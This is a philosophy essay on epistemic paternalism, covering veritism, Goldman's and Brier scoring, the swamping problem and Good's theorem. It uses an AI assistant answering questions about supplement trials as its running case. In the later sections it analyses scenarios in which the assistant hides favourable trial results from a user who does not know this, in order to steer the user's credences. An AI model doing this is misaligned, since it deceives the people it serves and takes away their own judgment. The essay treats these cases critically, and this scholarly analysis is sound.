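# True belief, understanding and epistemic agency as measures of being better off

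## What does it mean to leave someone better off by controlling what they learn?

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, to make them epistemically better off, which means better off in their beliefs, evidence, knowledge or understanding. Ordinary paternalism, such as a seat-belt law, restricts people's actions for their own good, while epistemic paternalism affects what they read, hear or conclude. Possible examples include a social media company that ranks false news lower in its users' feeds and a doctor who tells a patient a diagnosis the patient had asked not to hear.

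The philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the subject of epistemic paternalism in a 1991 paper. More than twenty years later, Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, still called it the only substantive treatment. The literature has since grown, and AI assistants have given it a new application. A search engine lists sources for the user to compare. *Position* (2026) describes how an assistant combines searching, evaluating and synthesising into one step, and the user may see little of how it produced the answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes standards for such systems but leaves open when enforcing them would itself become paternalistic.

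Control over what someone learns takes two forms. Filtering is choosing which evidence reaches a person. Steering is influencing what the person concludes, through verdicts, framing, order, emphasis or questions. People who do either often defend it as being in that person's interests. Whether that defence holds depends on what "better off" means.

### The judge and the jury

Goldman's central example is the criminal trial. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, judges keep some relevant evidence from jurors, such as hearsay or the defendant's past crimes. Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. The excluded evidence may be true, but jurors tend to give an old conviction too much weight, so hearing about it may make them more likely to get the present case wrong. In a passage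 that Pritchard quotes, Goldman compares the rules to parents keeping dangerous toys away from children.

The case is awkward for a principle most philosophers accept, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have and gather more when they can easily do so. One would expect a matching rule that anyone who controls another person's evidence should hand over all of it. Goldman spelled out such a rule and used the courtroom as a counterexample, because jurors come closer to the truth when the judge withholds some of the evidence.

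The jury is a poor example of doing someone a favour, though, because the main beneficiaries are the defendants, as Pritchard notes and Goldman himself acknowledged. Jackson argues in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?* that the judge mostly cares about justice. If jurors' false beliefs somehow led to the guilty being convicted and the innocent going free, the judge would probably lose interest in correcting those beliefs. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, calls paternalism direct when the person interfered with is also the one who benefits, indirect when somebody else benefits, and mixed when the interferer also has non-epistemic reasons. The jury case is mixed and, on Pritchard's reading, largely indirect, so a judge can defend excluding evidence without claiming that it benefits the jurors.

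Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, describes a simpler case. You overhear a stranger in a library say that she has come for books on the Vietnam War, about which she knows little. You know the subject well and are standing by the shelf. One of the books presents unsourced anecdotes as fact, so you hide it in your bag until she has gone. Since there is no defendant to protect, any justification for hiding the book has to be that she is better off for it.

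### Three conditions, one of them unfinished

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends interference of this sort at book length. People know that human beings are prone to bias, he argues, but they overrate their own reasoning. Each of us sees why others should take advice and use reasoning aids, and does not see why we should. Offering help will therefore often fail, and sometimes somebody has to interfere. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, sets out the definition that goes with this defence. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if and only if it meets three conditions:

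1. Interference: it limits a person's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
2. Non-consultation: the interferer does not consult the person on whether to interfere.
3. Improvement: the interferer acts in order to make the person epistemically better off.

Interference covers more than hiding things. Jackson includes giving people evidence they did not want, such as the ending of a film. On her account, a teacher also interferes by presenting two theories and stressing simplicity without mentioning explanatory power, so that the class comes to favour the simpler one. The order of evidence matters too, since people often reach different conclusions when the same material is presented in a different order. Bullock adds deception and coercion. Her example of deception is a teacher who presents Newton's mechanics as the complete account of motion to make quantum mechanics easier to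 learn later.

Jackson objects to the non-consultation condition. Someone could ask permission, hear "no" and go ahead anyway, which looks paternalistic even though they consulted the person. She would instead require that the person did not consent. Kitsik, in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, answers most of this objection by reading the original condition so that asking and then not listening also counts as failing to consult. On Croce's account, an interference is paternalistic even if the person would have welcomed it, because the interferer acted regardless of what that person thought.

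The improvement condition concerns the interferer's purpose. If you hide a book to leave a reader better informed, you have acted paternalistically even if you choose the wrong book and leave them worse informed. Likely results matter to the separate question of whether an interference is justified. According to Croce's summary, Ahlstrom-Vij requires that interferers can show from the available evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives. He also requires that their non-epistemic reasons favour the interference or at least do not count against it. Making people "better off" is therefore both the aim that makes an act paternalistic and a standard the act must meet to be justified. The phrase has no definite meaning in either use until someone says what being epistemically better off consists in.

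*Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) describes a gifted mathematics student who meets Hilbert's third problem for the first time. His professor knows that mathematicians solved it long ago, but she tells him neither the solution nor that one exists, because she thinks he will understand the problem better and become a better mathematician by struggling with it. She has made him worse off if we count the truths he holds that afternoon, but she has probably helped him if we consider his understanding a month later. Someone who cares only about true beliefs can answer that his sharper skills will bring him more of them in the long run. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about his career, and the professor would need some evidence for it.

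Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both fill in the improvement condition with true belief. Pritchard and Croce want a broader account that takes in understanding and, for Croce, intellectual virtues. Jackson leaves the question open on purpose and requires only that the interference be for the person's "own epistemic good". The main candidates are these:

- True belief: a person is better off when more of what they believe is true and less of it is false. Veritism is the view that this is the only fundamental epistemic good.
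- Justification: a person is better off when they have good reasons for a belief and hold it because of those reasons.
- Understanding: a person is better off when they grasp why something is so, or how a subject hangs together, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases.
- Epistemic agency: a person is better off when they can direct their own inquiry and form their own judgments, and do so.

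Epistemic agency can conflict sharply with true belief and understanding. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that responsible judgment has to originate with the person judging. On that view, a system that hands over a verified conclusion has judged in the user's place, however accurate the conclusion is.

Applying any of these measures also requires deciding which questions count. Simpson points out that for Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, a true belief benefits a person only to the extent that it bears on something that interests them. His example is that 60,817 people attended an Australian football final in September 1998. Most readers who learn this gain a true belief but no benefit. Interests also change. The woman in the library may start with the war and become absorbed in war photography or in the battles her father fought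 in, and the bad book might have been a decent place to start on some of that. An interferer who doesn't ask the other person which questions matter to them has to guess, and keep guessing as the answers change.

"Serving her interests" is also ambiguous, because it can mean helping her know more or making her life go better. Being better informed can make a patient more miserable.

### Summarising and interfering

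Anyone who tells someone something chooses what to include. Most people who are asked the time round it to the nearest minute or five minutes, with the questioner's needs in mind but without consulting them. Kitsik reports Medvecky's argument that such everyday testimony seems to fit the definition of epistemic paternalism, and that paternalism is therefore mostly harmless. Others take the same examples to show that the definition is too loose. Jackson notes that even the author of a philosophy book changes the course of strangers' inquiries, and she would narrow the definition to interference that is intentional and significant. She admits that "significant" still needs to be defined.

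Suppose the literature on a technical subject supports two findings, and the public has no practical way of reading it. One group of researchers publishes a short, representative summary. They leave out most of the methods and the minor results, but readers can still make up their own minds about the questions they came with. A second group wants the public to accept a particular conclusion. The conclusion is true, but they fear that the second finding will put people off it, so they publish only the first. This group withholds evidence from the public as the judge does from the jury.

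Both reports leave out far more than they include, but the second group chose its omission to secure a conclusion and left readers no reasonable way to discover what was missing. Both features matter. A summary need not mention every finding, provided that readers can find the rest without much trouble. Some cases are less clear. Researchers who put the inconvenient finding in a late footnote have published it, in a sense, and it is hard to say whether they have interfered with anyone.

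Steering needs a slightly different test, because it can happen without withholding any information. Kitsik imagines a doctor who tells a patient that the chance of surviving an operation is 99 per cent, rather than that the chance of dying is 1 per cent, because the first wording makes the patient more likely to agree. Kitsik's test is whether the patient, on finding out, could reasonably regard the choice of words as an intrusion on their control over their own beliefs. She thinks so, because the doctor could have recommended the operation openly and given the reasons.

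She applies the same test to withheld evidence. Instead of withholding it, one could openly teach people about the bias that makes it misleading. She grants that this is slower and more expensive, and that it may leave people less accurate than filtering would. Her test gives only a reason against interfering, which other reasons can outweigh. Jurors could therefore reasonably resent the exclusion of evidence even when it is justified.

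### A question about a supplement

A small example makes the choices easier to compare. A person asks an AI assistant whether a certain supplement improves sleep. Researchers have run four trials. Three sound ones found no effect, and one small, flawed trial found a large effect. The assistant expects the person to overrate the flawed trial, much as a judge expects jurors to overrate an old conviction. It has four options:

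- (a) give only the verdict, that the supplement does not appear to improve sleep;
- (b) give the verdict together with the three sound trials, and leave out the flawed one;
- (c) present all four trials and explain what is wrong with the flawed one;
- (d) lead the person through the trials, with questions, before giving any verdict.

Unlike the jury case, this one involves no third party like the defendant. The person is asking for themselves, and the money and lost sleep are theirs, so leaving something out must be justified by their own good. The flawed trial also provides some evidence, though it is weak, and not mentioning it is different from lying.

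Whether (a) or (b) goes beyond summarising depends on why the assistant left out the fourth trial. The reason is hard to tell, but one can ask whether the assistant would have included the trial if it had expected the person to weigh it correctly. If so, the assistant left it out to secure the conclusion, and (b) closely resembles the report with one finding. Option (a) withholds more evidence than (b), but does so openly. Someone who receives only a verdict knows that they have not seen the studies and can ask for them, while someone who receives three studies may well assume that there are only three.

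Option (c) includes all the trials and steers openly, by argument, but it makes the answer longer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that users may find such added context irrelevant or pedantic. Option (d) steers through questions and the order in which it presents information. It also delays the one thing the person asked for, and someone who wanted a quick answer could fairly call that interference too.

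The assistant could ask which kind of answer the person wants, and the reply would settle much of the matter. Simpson holds that consulting the person along the way turns an interference into collaborative help. But the example assumes that the assistant chooses without asking.

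## How does a truth-only account measure improvement?

To judge whether the assistant's answer about the supplement left the user better off, a veritist compares how accurate the user's beliefs were before and after it. How the assistant produced the change matters only if it affects the accuracy of the user's beliefs, now or later. To reach a verdict on a real case, veritists also have to decide how to score a partly right belief and how to add up scores across several questions, and they disagree about both.

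### What "fundamental" means

Veritists hold that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good. Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, calls something a fundamental epistemic good if it is valuable for its own sake from a purely epistemic point of view, which leaves out any practical or moral use. Veritists accept that justification, knowledge and understanding are worth having, but say that their epistemic value comes from being a means to truth. On this account, we want justified beliefs because they are more likely to be true. Veritists treat understanding in much the same way, pointing to the true beliefs that come with it.

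In *Getting it Right*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm (2012) call a good fundamental only if it has non-instrumental value that does not come entirely from its parts. Non-instrumental value is value beyond usefulness as a means. They allow that knowledge can have such value, because anyone who knows something already believes something true, so knowledge is more than a means to true belief. But a veritist can say that knowledge owes this value to the true belief it contains, and so is not fundamental.

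Sylvan, in *Veritism Unswamped*, thinks that veritists were wrong to rely so heavily on means and ends. Appreciating a beautiful object doesn't produce more beauty, but it is good because it is a fitting way to value something good. Sylvan proposes that justified belief and knowledge are good in the same way, as ways of valuing accuracy. Greco (2021), in *Pritchard's Case for Veritism*, agrees that a belief can be related to truth other than as a means to it, but concludes that this is a problem for veritism, because justification and knowledge then seem valuable for their own sake. Part of this dispute is verbal, since Greco, following Pritchard, calls every non-instrumental epistemic good fundamental, while Sylvan uses the word only for whatever explains the value of the other epistemic goods.

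### Goldman's measure

Goldman proposed a numerical measure for this view in his 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World*. Olsson (2011) explains in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* that the value of a person's beliefs on a question equals their credence in the true answer, provided that the question interests them. If Mary wonders whether it will rain tomorrow, has a credence of 0.8 that it will, and it does rain, her belief is worth 0.8. If it stays dry, her belief is worth 0.2, her credence in the true answer. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (2009) applies this approach to institutions such as libel law and the courts, which he judges by whether they lead people towards true beliefs or false ones.

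When a practice affects several people, Goldman averages their credences in the truth. In his example, four people's credences in something true change from 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean rises from 0.55 to 0.75, although the third person's credence drops from 0.9 to 0.6. If an assistant's answers had this effect on four users, its developer could truthfully report that users were better informed on average, even though one of them was worse off. Ahlstrom-Vij's requirement is stricter because everyone affected must be highly likely to benefit.

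Goldman also averages over many uses of a practice, since any method can succeed once by luck. Imagine an assistant that lowers users' credence that a supplement works to 0.1, whichever supplement they ask about. The resulting value is 0.9 if the supplement is useless and 0.1 if it is effective. When a practice's success depends on which answer is true, as it does here, Olsson weights each result by the probability of that answer. If one supplement in five works, the assistant gets a fairly high average score of 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), even though it ignores the evidence.

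### Why the Brier penalty discourages overconfidence

Goldman's measure is linear, so each extra hundredth of credence in the truth is worth the same. As a result, it rewards overconfidence when someone has to settle on a credence without knowing the truth. Suppose the evidence gives a treatment a 0.7 chance of working. Someone who adopts a credence of 0.7 that it works can expect a value of 0.58, because there is a 0.7 chance that their belief will be worth 0.7 and a 0.3 chance that it will be worth 0.3. Someone who becomes certain that it works can expect 0.7. In general, if the chance is *p* and the credence is *x*, the expected value is *px* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*). Whenever *p* is above one half, this rises until *x* reaches 1.

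The Brier penalty avoids this. For a credence of *x*, it is (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if the claim is false, so lower is better. With the same 0.7 chance, a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, which is lower than for any other credence. Certainty has an expected penalty of 0.30. This makes the Brier penalty a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that people can expect their best score only by adopting the credence that matches the probabilities as they see them.

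With small changes to the Brier formula, the best credence no longer matches the chance. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard's *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* compares the Brier penalty, which uses an exponent of 2, with rules that use 3/2 or 3. For a chance of 0.7, the best credence is about 0.84 with the exponent 3/2 and about 0.60 with the exponent 3. Goldman's measure is equivalent to an exponent of 1, which makes the best credence 1.

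The choice of rule would affect how an assistant should guide a user's beliefs. Suppose it estimates a 70 per cent chance that the supplement does nothing. If its developers judged it by Goldman's measure, it would do best to leave the user certain that the supplement does nothing, whereas under the Brier penalty it would do best to convey its uncertainty. Goldman also argued that people who accurately estimate the reliability of new evidence, and update on it, are objectively likely to end up closer to the truth. Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on probabilistic inference*, replied that getting closer to the truth in Goldman's sense is less valuable than it sounds.

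### One answer, two questions

An answer to one question often changes what people think about another. Suppose the supplement does not improve sleep, but a different one would help with the user's migraines. The assistant's answer raises the user's credence that the first does not improve sleep from 0.6 to 0.9. It also makes the user more sceptical of supplements in general, so their credence that the second would help with their migraines falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

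| | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's measure, equal weights | 1.20 | 1.30 | gain of 0.10 |
| Brier penalty, equal weights | 0.32 | 0.37 | loss of 0.05 |
| Goldman's measure, sleep counted double | 1.80 | 2.20 | gain of 0.40 |
| Brier penalty, sleep counted double | 0.48 | 0.38 | gain of 0.10 |

With equal weights, the user has gained by Goldman's measure, because a rise of 0.3 outweighs a fall of 0.2. But the user has lost by the Brier penalty, which falls by 0.15 on the sleep question (from 0.16 to 0.01) and rises by 0.20 on the migraine question (from 0.16 to 0.36). This penalty squares the distance from the truth, so each further step away adds more to it than the one before.

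If the user cares twice as much about sleep, both rules show a gain. The Brier total improves whenever the sleep question counts for more than one and a third times as much as the migraine question, and Goldman's total improves whenever it counts for more than two thirds as much. Between those weights, two veritists who agree on every fact about the user but use different rules could disagree about whether the assistant left the user better off. A developer who chose the rule and the weights afterwards could report either a gain or a loss.

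Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue that a commitment to truth does not settle the choice of scoring rule. Teachers who care about accuracy mark tests in different ways. Those training doctors, for example, may deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. The rules with exponents of 3/2 and 3 also give full confidence in the truth the best score and improve the score of anyone who moves closer to it. Veritists who insist on strictly proper rules therefore seem to value something besides accuracy, such as a suitable attitude to risk.

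The philosopher Levinstein offers another defence of proper rules, valuing a credence by the decisions it is likely to lead to. Under some natural assumptions, averaging over those decisions produces a proper scoring rule, and this holds when one person evaluates another's credence, as an interferer does. That seems a good reason to prefer the Brier penalty to Goldman's measure when judging an assistant, since users act on what it tells them. But this reason is practical, and Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object that inaccurate credences can be useful and accurate ones pointless or harmful. Proper rules can also disagree with one another. Dunn points out in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that different scoring rules can rank the same credences differently for accuracy.

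### Counting blades of grass

If truth is the only fundamental epistemic good, people become epistemically better off by gaining true beliefs, however trivial. Someone who counts the blades of grass on a lawn gains one true belief, and someone who memorises a telephone directory gains thousands. On this account, an assistant could also make its users much better off by adding accurate trivia about bottle sizes and label colours to every reply.

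Philosophers often illustrate this problem with a choice between two doors. One leads to the exact distance between two grains of sand, and the other leads to an explanation of how stars form. Each is a single truth, so an inquirer who cared only about truth would supposedly have no preference. Almost everyone would choose the explanation, so critics conclude that significance must be an epistemic good in addition to truth.

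Goldman already provides one reply by restricting the account to questions that interest someone, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm develop it. They note that veritism says *only* true beliefs have fundamental epistemic value, which does not imply that *all* true beliefs do. Their example of a trivial truth is whether the number of people who have ever visited the David Hume memorial is even. It would matter a good deal to someone with a large bet on the answer. On their view, a true belief is significant to the degree that it answers questions we think worth pursuing, whether for practical reasons or out of curiosity. Significance determines how much value the truth has, so it does not need to be a second good. A veritist can also use significance to give the sleep question its double weight.

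Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, describes Goldman as committed to maximising the number of true beliefs and treating them all as equal. But Olsson, as well as Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm, cite passages from Goldman's 1999 book that tie value to interest. Their reading seems better, at least of that book.

A drawback of weighting truths by interest is that their value then depends on people's psychology. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm accept this and add that people share enough natural curiosity to make some questions matter to nearly everyone. They also report that Goldman lets the interests of a person's society count. An interferer could use this allowance to claim credit for improving people's beliefs on questions they never cared about.

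Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, challenges an earlier step in the argument. An inquirer would rather know that "Affan has a daughter and a son" than that "Affan has a daughter", but this preference is compatible with veritism because the first sentence contains more truth. The same is true of the sentences about sand and stars, but their grammar hides it. Stating how far apart two grains of sand are also involves stating that each exists and that each is a grain of sand, so the sentence might count as one truth, three or five. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs it takes to empty the bottle. Nobody has shown that the two doors hide equal amounts of truth, so a preference for the stars may be a preference for more truth.

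This blocks the objection but doesn't provide a way to measure truth, and it creates a problem for anyone who adds up scores. The table counts "does the supplement improve sleep?" as one question, but someone could split it into whether the supplement helps people fall asleep and whether it helps them stay asleep. If the user's credence in the truth rose from 0.6 to 0.9 on each, the Brier total for all three questions would fall from 0.48 to 0.38. The loss would become a gain, as it did when the sleep question counted double, even though the user cared no more about sleep than before.

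Pritchard agrees that veritists should stop counting beliefs. He thinks that loving the truth leads people to prefer the deep truth about stars, because it gives them a firmer grip on the nature of things. He doesn't explain this preference by the number of further truths they could derive from it, since in some odd cases a trivial truth might yield more. He proposes to start from the intellectually virtuous inquirer, who wants accurate beliefs for their own sake, and to work out what valuing truth involves from what such a person would pursue.

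"A grip on the nature of things" may be a second epistemic good, distinct from truth. Pritchard anticipates this objection and replies that the virtuous inquirer's preference is part of what it means to care about truth. He also admits that a precise formula cannot be given. His account may describe a good inquirer better than Goldman's does, but the assistant's developers could not use it to determine whether the user in the table had gained or lost.

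### The swamping problem

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes two people who correctly believe that the Yankees are a good baseball team. Yolanda believes it because she has studied the team's statistics, and Steve because he likes their pinstriped uniforms. Yolanda seems to be in the better position, and most philosophers would say that only she knows the team is good. The swamping problem is that veritists seem unable to explain why her position is better.

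Philosophers first aimed it at reliabilism, the view (also Goldman's) that knowledge is, roughly, true belief produced by a process that usually produces true beliefs. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, argues that the real target is veritism, and states the problem in this form:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, and that good is already present, the property adds no value.
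2. Epistemic properties, such as being justified or reliably produced, are valuable only as means to true belief. (This is veritism.)
3. Therefore knowledge is no more valuable than mere true belief.

The usual illustration of the first premise is the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's example of a cup of coffee. People value a reliable coffee machine because it makes good coffee. If a bad machine happened to make an identical, delicious cup, nobody would pay more for the one from the reliable machine. The second premise treats good evidence and reliable methods like the machine, as valuable for what they produce. If one user learns the truth about the supplement from a well-tested assistant, and another learns it from a poor one that happened to be right, the argument implies that their beliefs are equally valuable.

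Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, offer two replies. One looks to the future. A driver on the way to the Greek town of Larissa has to choose the right road at two forks, with only a navigation system for help. At the first fork the system gives the right direction. If the system is reliable, the driver will probably hear the right direction at the second fork too, and if the first answer was a fluke there is no reason to expect this. Knowledge is therefore more valuable than a lucky true belief because it makes further true beliefs more likely. Goldman and Olsson say that this depends on four things being generally true:

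- People meet the same kind of problem again.
- The method they used before is still available.
- They use it again if it seemed to work.
- A method that is reliable in one situation is reliable in similar ones.

Pritchard objects that Goldman and Olsson show why a reliable source, such as a good navigation system, is worth having, but not why a particular true belief is better for having come from one. Goldman and Olsson would answer that they are comparing whole situations and do not claim that the process adds value to the belief. Their comparison is more useful for asking whether a person is better off, because someone with a reliable source is more likely to form true beliefs in the future. Whether a given source has this effect is an empirical question. An assistant that is reliable about supplements may be poor on drug interactions, in which case a user who learns to trust it may do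 worse when asking about those.

Goldman and Olsson's other reply, which Goldman prefers, is that something can begin as a means and come to have value of its own. They suggest that we first valued good motives because they usually lead to good actions, and now value them even when nothing comes of them. A good action done from a good motive seems better than the same action done from a bad one. Reliable ways of forming beliefs may have acquired independent value in the same way. Goldman and Olsson admit that most means do not, as relief from a headache is no better for having come from an aspirin.

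Pritchard thinks that reliability is more like money than like a good motive. Misers come to love money for itself, but their loving it does not make it valuable for its own sake. Goldman and Olsson had anticipated the objection that they were explaining why people value things rather than what is valuable. They reply that philosophers' evidence about epistemic value consists of intuitions, so a psychological account of those intuitions is relevant. Their account may explain why Yolanda's belief strikes us as better, but a strict veritist could still conclude that we are mistaken.

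Pritchard's own solution is to accept a more limited conclusion. "Epistemic value" can mean a distinctively epistemic kind of value, or it can mean the value, of whatever kind, that an epistemic state such as knowledge happens to have. Veritism is a claim about the distinctively epistemic kind. The argument therefore establishes only that knowledge is no more *epistemically* valuable than true belief, and leaves open whether knowledge is more valuable overall. It may be more useful, or more of an achievement. (Whether it makes a person's life go better is a further question again.)

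This rescues veritism from contradiction, but it matters for anyone who uses veritism to defend filtering or steering. If working the answer out would have given a user a practical or ethical benefit, a measure of epistemic improvement will not count it. A veritist could sincerely report that the user had lost nothing epistemically.

In his later papers Pritchard adds a reply that appeals only to epistemic value. The swamping argument compares two individual beliefs, and he sees no reason for a veritist to accept that restriction. Yolanda's knowledge comes with many other true beliefs about the team's record, and Steve has nothing comparable. Sylvan goes further and rejects the second premise. If justified belief is good as a way of valuing accuracy, Yolanda's belief is epistemically better than Steve's even on the single question of whether the team is good.

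In the supplement case, the result depends on which questions we score. Suppose the assistant can bring the user to a credence of 0.9 either with a bare verdict or by going through all four trials. If we score only the question the user asked, the two answers score the same, and so would a trick that produced the same credence. If we also score what the user believes about the trials, the fuller answer probably scores higher, because it leaves them with true beliefs about what the researchers found and why the small study misleads. But on Goldman's measure those beliefs count only if the user is interested in the trials, and someone who just wants to know whether to buy the pills may not be.

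## When does a truth-only measure favour withholding evidence?

Philosophers have proved that people who want accurate beliefs almost never have a reason to avoid free evidence. The proof assumes that the person whose beliefs will change also judges whether the change is an improvement. That assumption fails when an assistant decides what a user sees, and even someone who values only true belief can conclude that the assistant should sometimes withhold evidence.

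### Why people should want free evidence

Good's theorem is named after a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, though Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, state it as the rule that a rational agent makes any free and relevant observation before choosing what to do. An observation is free if it takes no money or time and the agent loses no opportunities by making it. Making the observation must also not affect the outcome.

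Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with an imaginary tax system. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state can't do worse, because the government could always pick the same regime everywhere. Similarly, someone who looks at the evidence before acting can choose the best act for each thing they might learn, and can still do whatever they would have done without looking.

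Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that people who revise their credences by Bayes' rule never expect free evidence to make them less accurate, if we measure accuracy with a strictly proper rule such as the Brier penalty. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply the odds they give a claim by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Whenever the evidence might change their credences, they expect it to make them more accurate.

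Suppose a user has a credence of 0.75 that a herbal tea relieves headaches. Researchers have run a trial of the tea, which had a 0.6 chance of a positive result if the tea works and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. A positive result would triple the user's odds from 3:1 to 9:1, a credence of 0.9. A negative result would halve the odds, leaving a credence of 0.6. The user considers the two results equally likely, and so expects a Brier penalty of 0.1875 without seeing the result and 0.165 after seeing it (the average of 0.09 and 0.24).

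True evidence can still mislead the user. Pettigrew imagines someone whose credences are 0.1 for sun, 0.4 for wind and 0.5 for rain, on a sunny day. They learn that it isn't rainy, and their credences in sun and wind double to 0.2 and 0.8. Their total Brier penalty rises from 1.22 to 1.28, because they are now confident of wind. (Goldman's measure would record a gain, since their credence in the true answer doubled.) The theorem only concerns what people can expect before they see the evidence, when the possible improvements outweigh the possible setbacks.

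It also requires that people can tell exactly what they have learned from the evidence. Ahmed and Salow discuss a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction down to the true one and its two neighbours, but the person looking can't tell precisely which three are left. Both neighbours of an odd number are even, and vice versa, so anyone who updates on the glance ends up with a credence of only one third in the truth about whether the number is odd or even. Their Brier penalty on that question rises from 0.25 to 0.44, and they could have predicted this. Such cases are unusual enough that an assistant reporting a trial result can mostly ignore them.

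### Why someone else may want to withhold it

Good's theorem uses the same credences to update on the evidence and to judge in advance whether the update will help. Its guarantee no longer holds if someone with different credences does the judging. Pruss (2025), in *Bayesianism and epistemic paternalism*, gives an example whose numbers fit the herbal tea case.

The assistant starts with a credence of 0.5 that the tea works. It then finds that the trial result was positive, which raises its credence to 0.75, the same as the user's current credence. If it tells the user about the result, the user's credence will rise to 0.9. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the assistant expects the user to score best with a credence that matches its own, so it expects disclosure to worsen the user's score. Under the Brier rule, the user's expected penalty is 0.1875 if the assistant withholds the result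 and 0.21 if it discloses it.

The user has made no mistake in reasoning. Both parties agree about how strongly the trial supports the tea and disagree only about how likely the tea was to work before the trial. In the assistant's view, the user was too optimistic then but now has the right credence by luck, and hearing the good news would push it too high.

Under the Brier penalty, if the assistant's credence is *p* and the user's is *x*, the assistant expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the user's credence, so the assistant should disclose evidence if doing so brings that credence closer to its own. It would share a negative result, which would lower its own credence to 0.33 and the user's from 0.75 to 0.6. With these starting credences, it would withhold a positive result only if that result was less than about five and a half times as likely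 if the tea works as if it doesn't. A stronger result would raise the assistant's credence so far above 0.75 that silence would leave the user's credence further from it than disclosure would.

Pruss treats the result as a problem for the theory that we should maximise expected epistemic utility, which here means expected accuracy. He calls it "not a happy conclusion" for that theory and does not recommend concealment. In a companion post, *Adding or averaging epistemic utilities?* (2025), he argues that people who start with equal credences should share what they find, because the hearer will end up with the speaker's own credence, which the speaker expects to score best.

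Even then, adding up accuracy across people can favour hiding evidence. Suppose everyone thinks there are either 1,000 other people or only 10, and considers the two equally likely. You then find evidence that lowers your credence in the larger number to 0.4. If there are 1,000 others, sharing the evidence makes all of them less accurate. With the Brier penalty, you expect a total penalty of about 145 if you share the evidence and 101.5 if you don't. Pruss constructs a similar case against averaging, and concludes that something is wrong with "epistemic utilitarianism".

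A veritist could accept all this and reply that veritism is a view about what is valuable, which leaves open whether we should maximise it. This reply seems fair, but an interferer cannot use it if their only defence is that interfering raised the user's expected accuracy.

### Judging the policy instead of the case

An assistant answers many questions, so it makes sense to compare policies before anyone has looked at the trial. The table gives the Brier penalty each party expects the user to receive.

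| Policy | Assistant expects | User expects |
|---|---|---|
| Never share the result | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Always share it | 0.260 | 0.165 |
| Hide only positive results, user unaware | 0.251 | 0.176 |
| Hide only positive results, user aware | 0.260 | 0.165 |

The assistant slightly prefers to hide positive results, although sharing everything achieves most of the reduction from 0.3125 to 0.251. The user would rather see everything. Such users' track record could help to settle the disagreement. If about three quarters of the claims they give a credence of 0.75 are true, the user's column is more accurate and sharing everything scores best. If only half are true, the assistant's column is closer. Developers who had not checked this record would be relying on the assistant's confidence in its own initial credence.

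*Information Validates the Prior* (2020) gives a more general result, which mostly supports sharing evidence. When two people start from different credences, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's credence, on average, closer to their own starting point. In the tea example, the assistant expects full disclosure to lower the user's credence from 0.75 to an average of 0.72.

But the user's average credence can improve while the expected Brier penalty gets worse. Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure the tea works, and a weak trial has a 0.55 chance of a positive result if the tea works and 0.45 if it doesn't. The assistant expects disclosure to raise the user's average credence from 0.750 to 0.752, but also to raise the penalty from 0.0675 to 0.0679. The result could move the user's credence up or down, and because the penalty squares errors, this spread increases the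 expected penalty. The effect is tiny, but a very confident assistant could therefore object to sharing weak evidence even as a policy.

### What the user infers from silence

Hiding only positive results works as long as the user doesn't realise the assistant is doing it. IanS, a commenter on Pruss's post, pointed out that people update on how they get evidence as well as on the evidence itself. If the user knows that the assistant always reports negative results, they can infer a positive result from silence and move to 0.9 anyway. The assistant's small advantage then disappears, as the last row of the table shows.

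Pruss replied that the user might not suspect anything. He added that sometimes the alternative to the hidden evidence would hardly have been worth mentioning. Someone who saw an apparent miracle in the last five minutes has striking evidence, but nobody expects people to report regularly that they have seen no miracles, so one can infer little from their silence.

People often fail to draw the inference from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed what was favourable and withheld the rest, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. An assistant could therefore probably hide positive results for some time without users noticing. But the benefit would depend on users misreading its silence, and would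 be lost if its developers published the policy.

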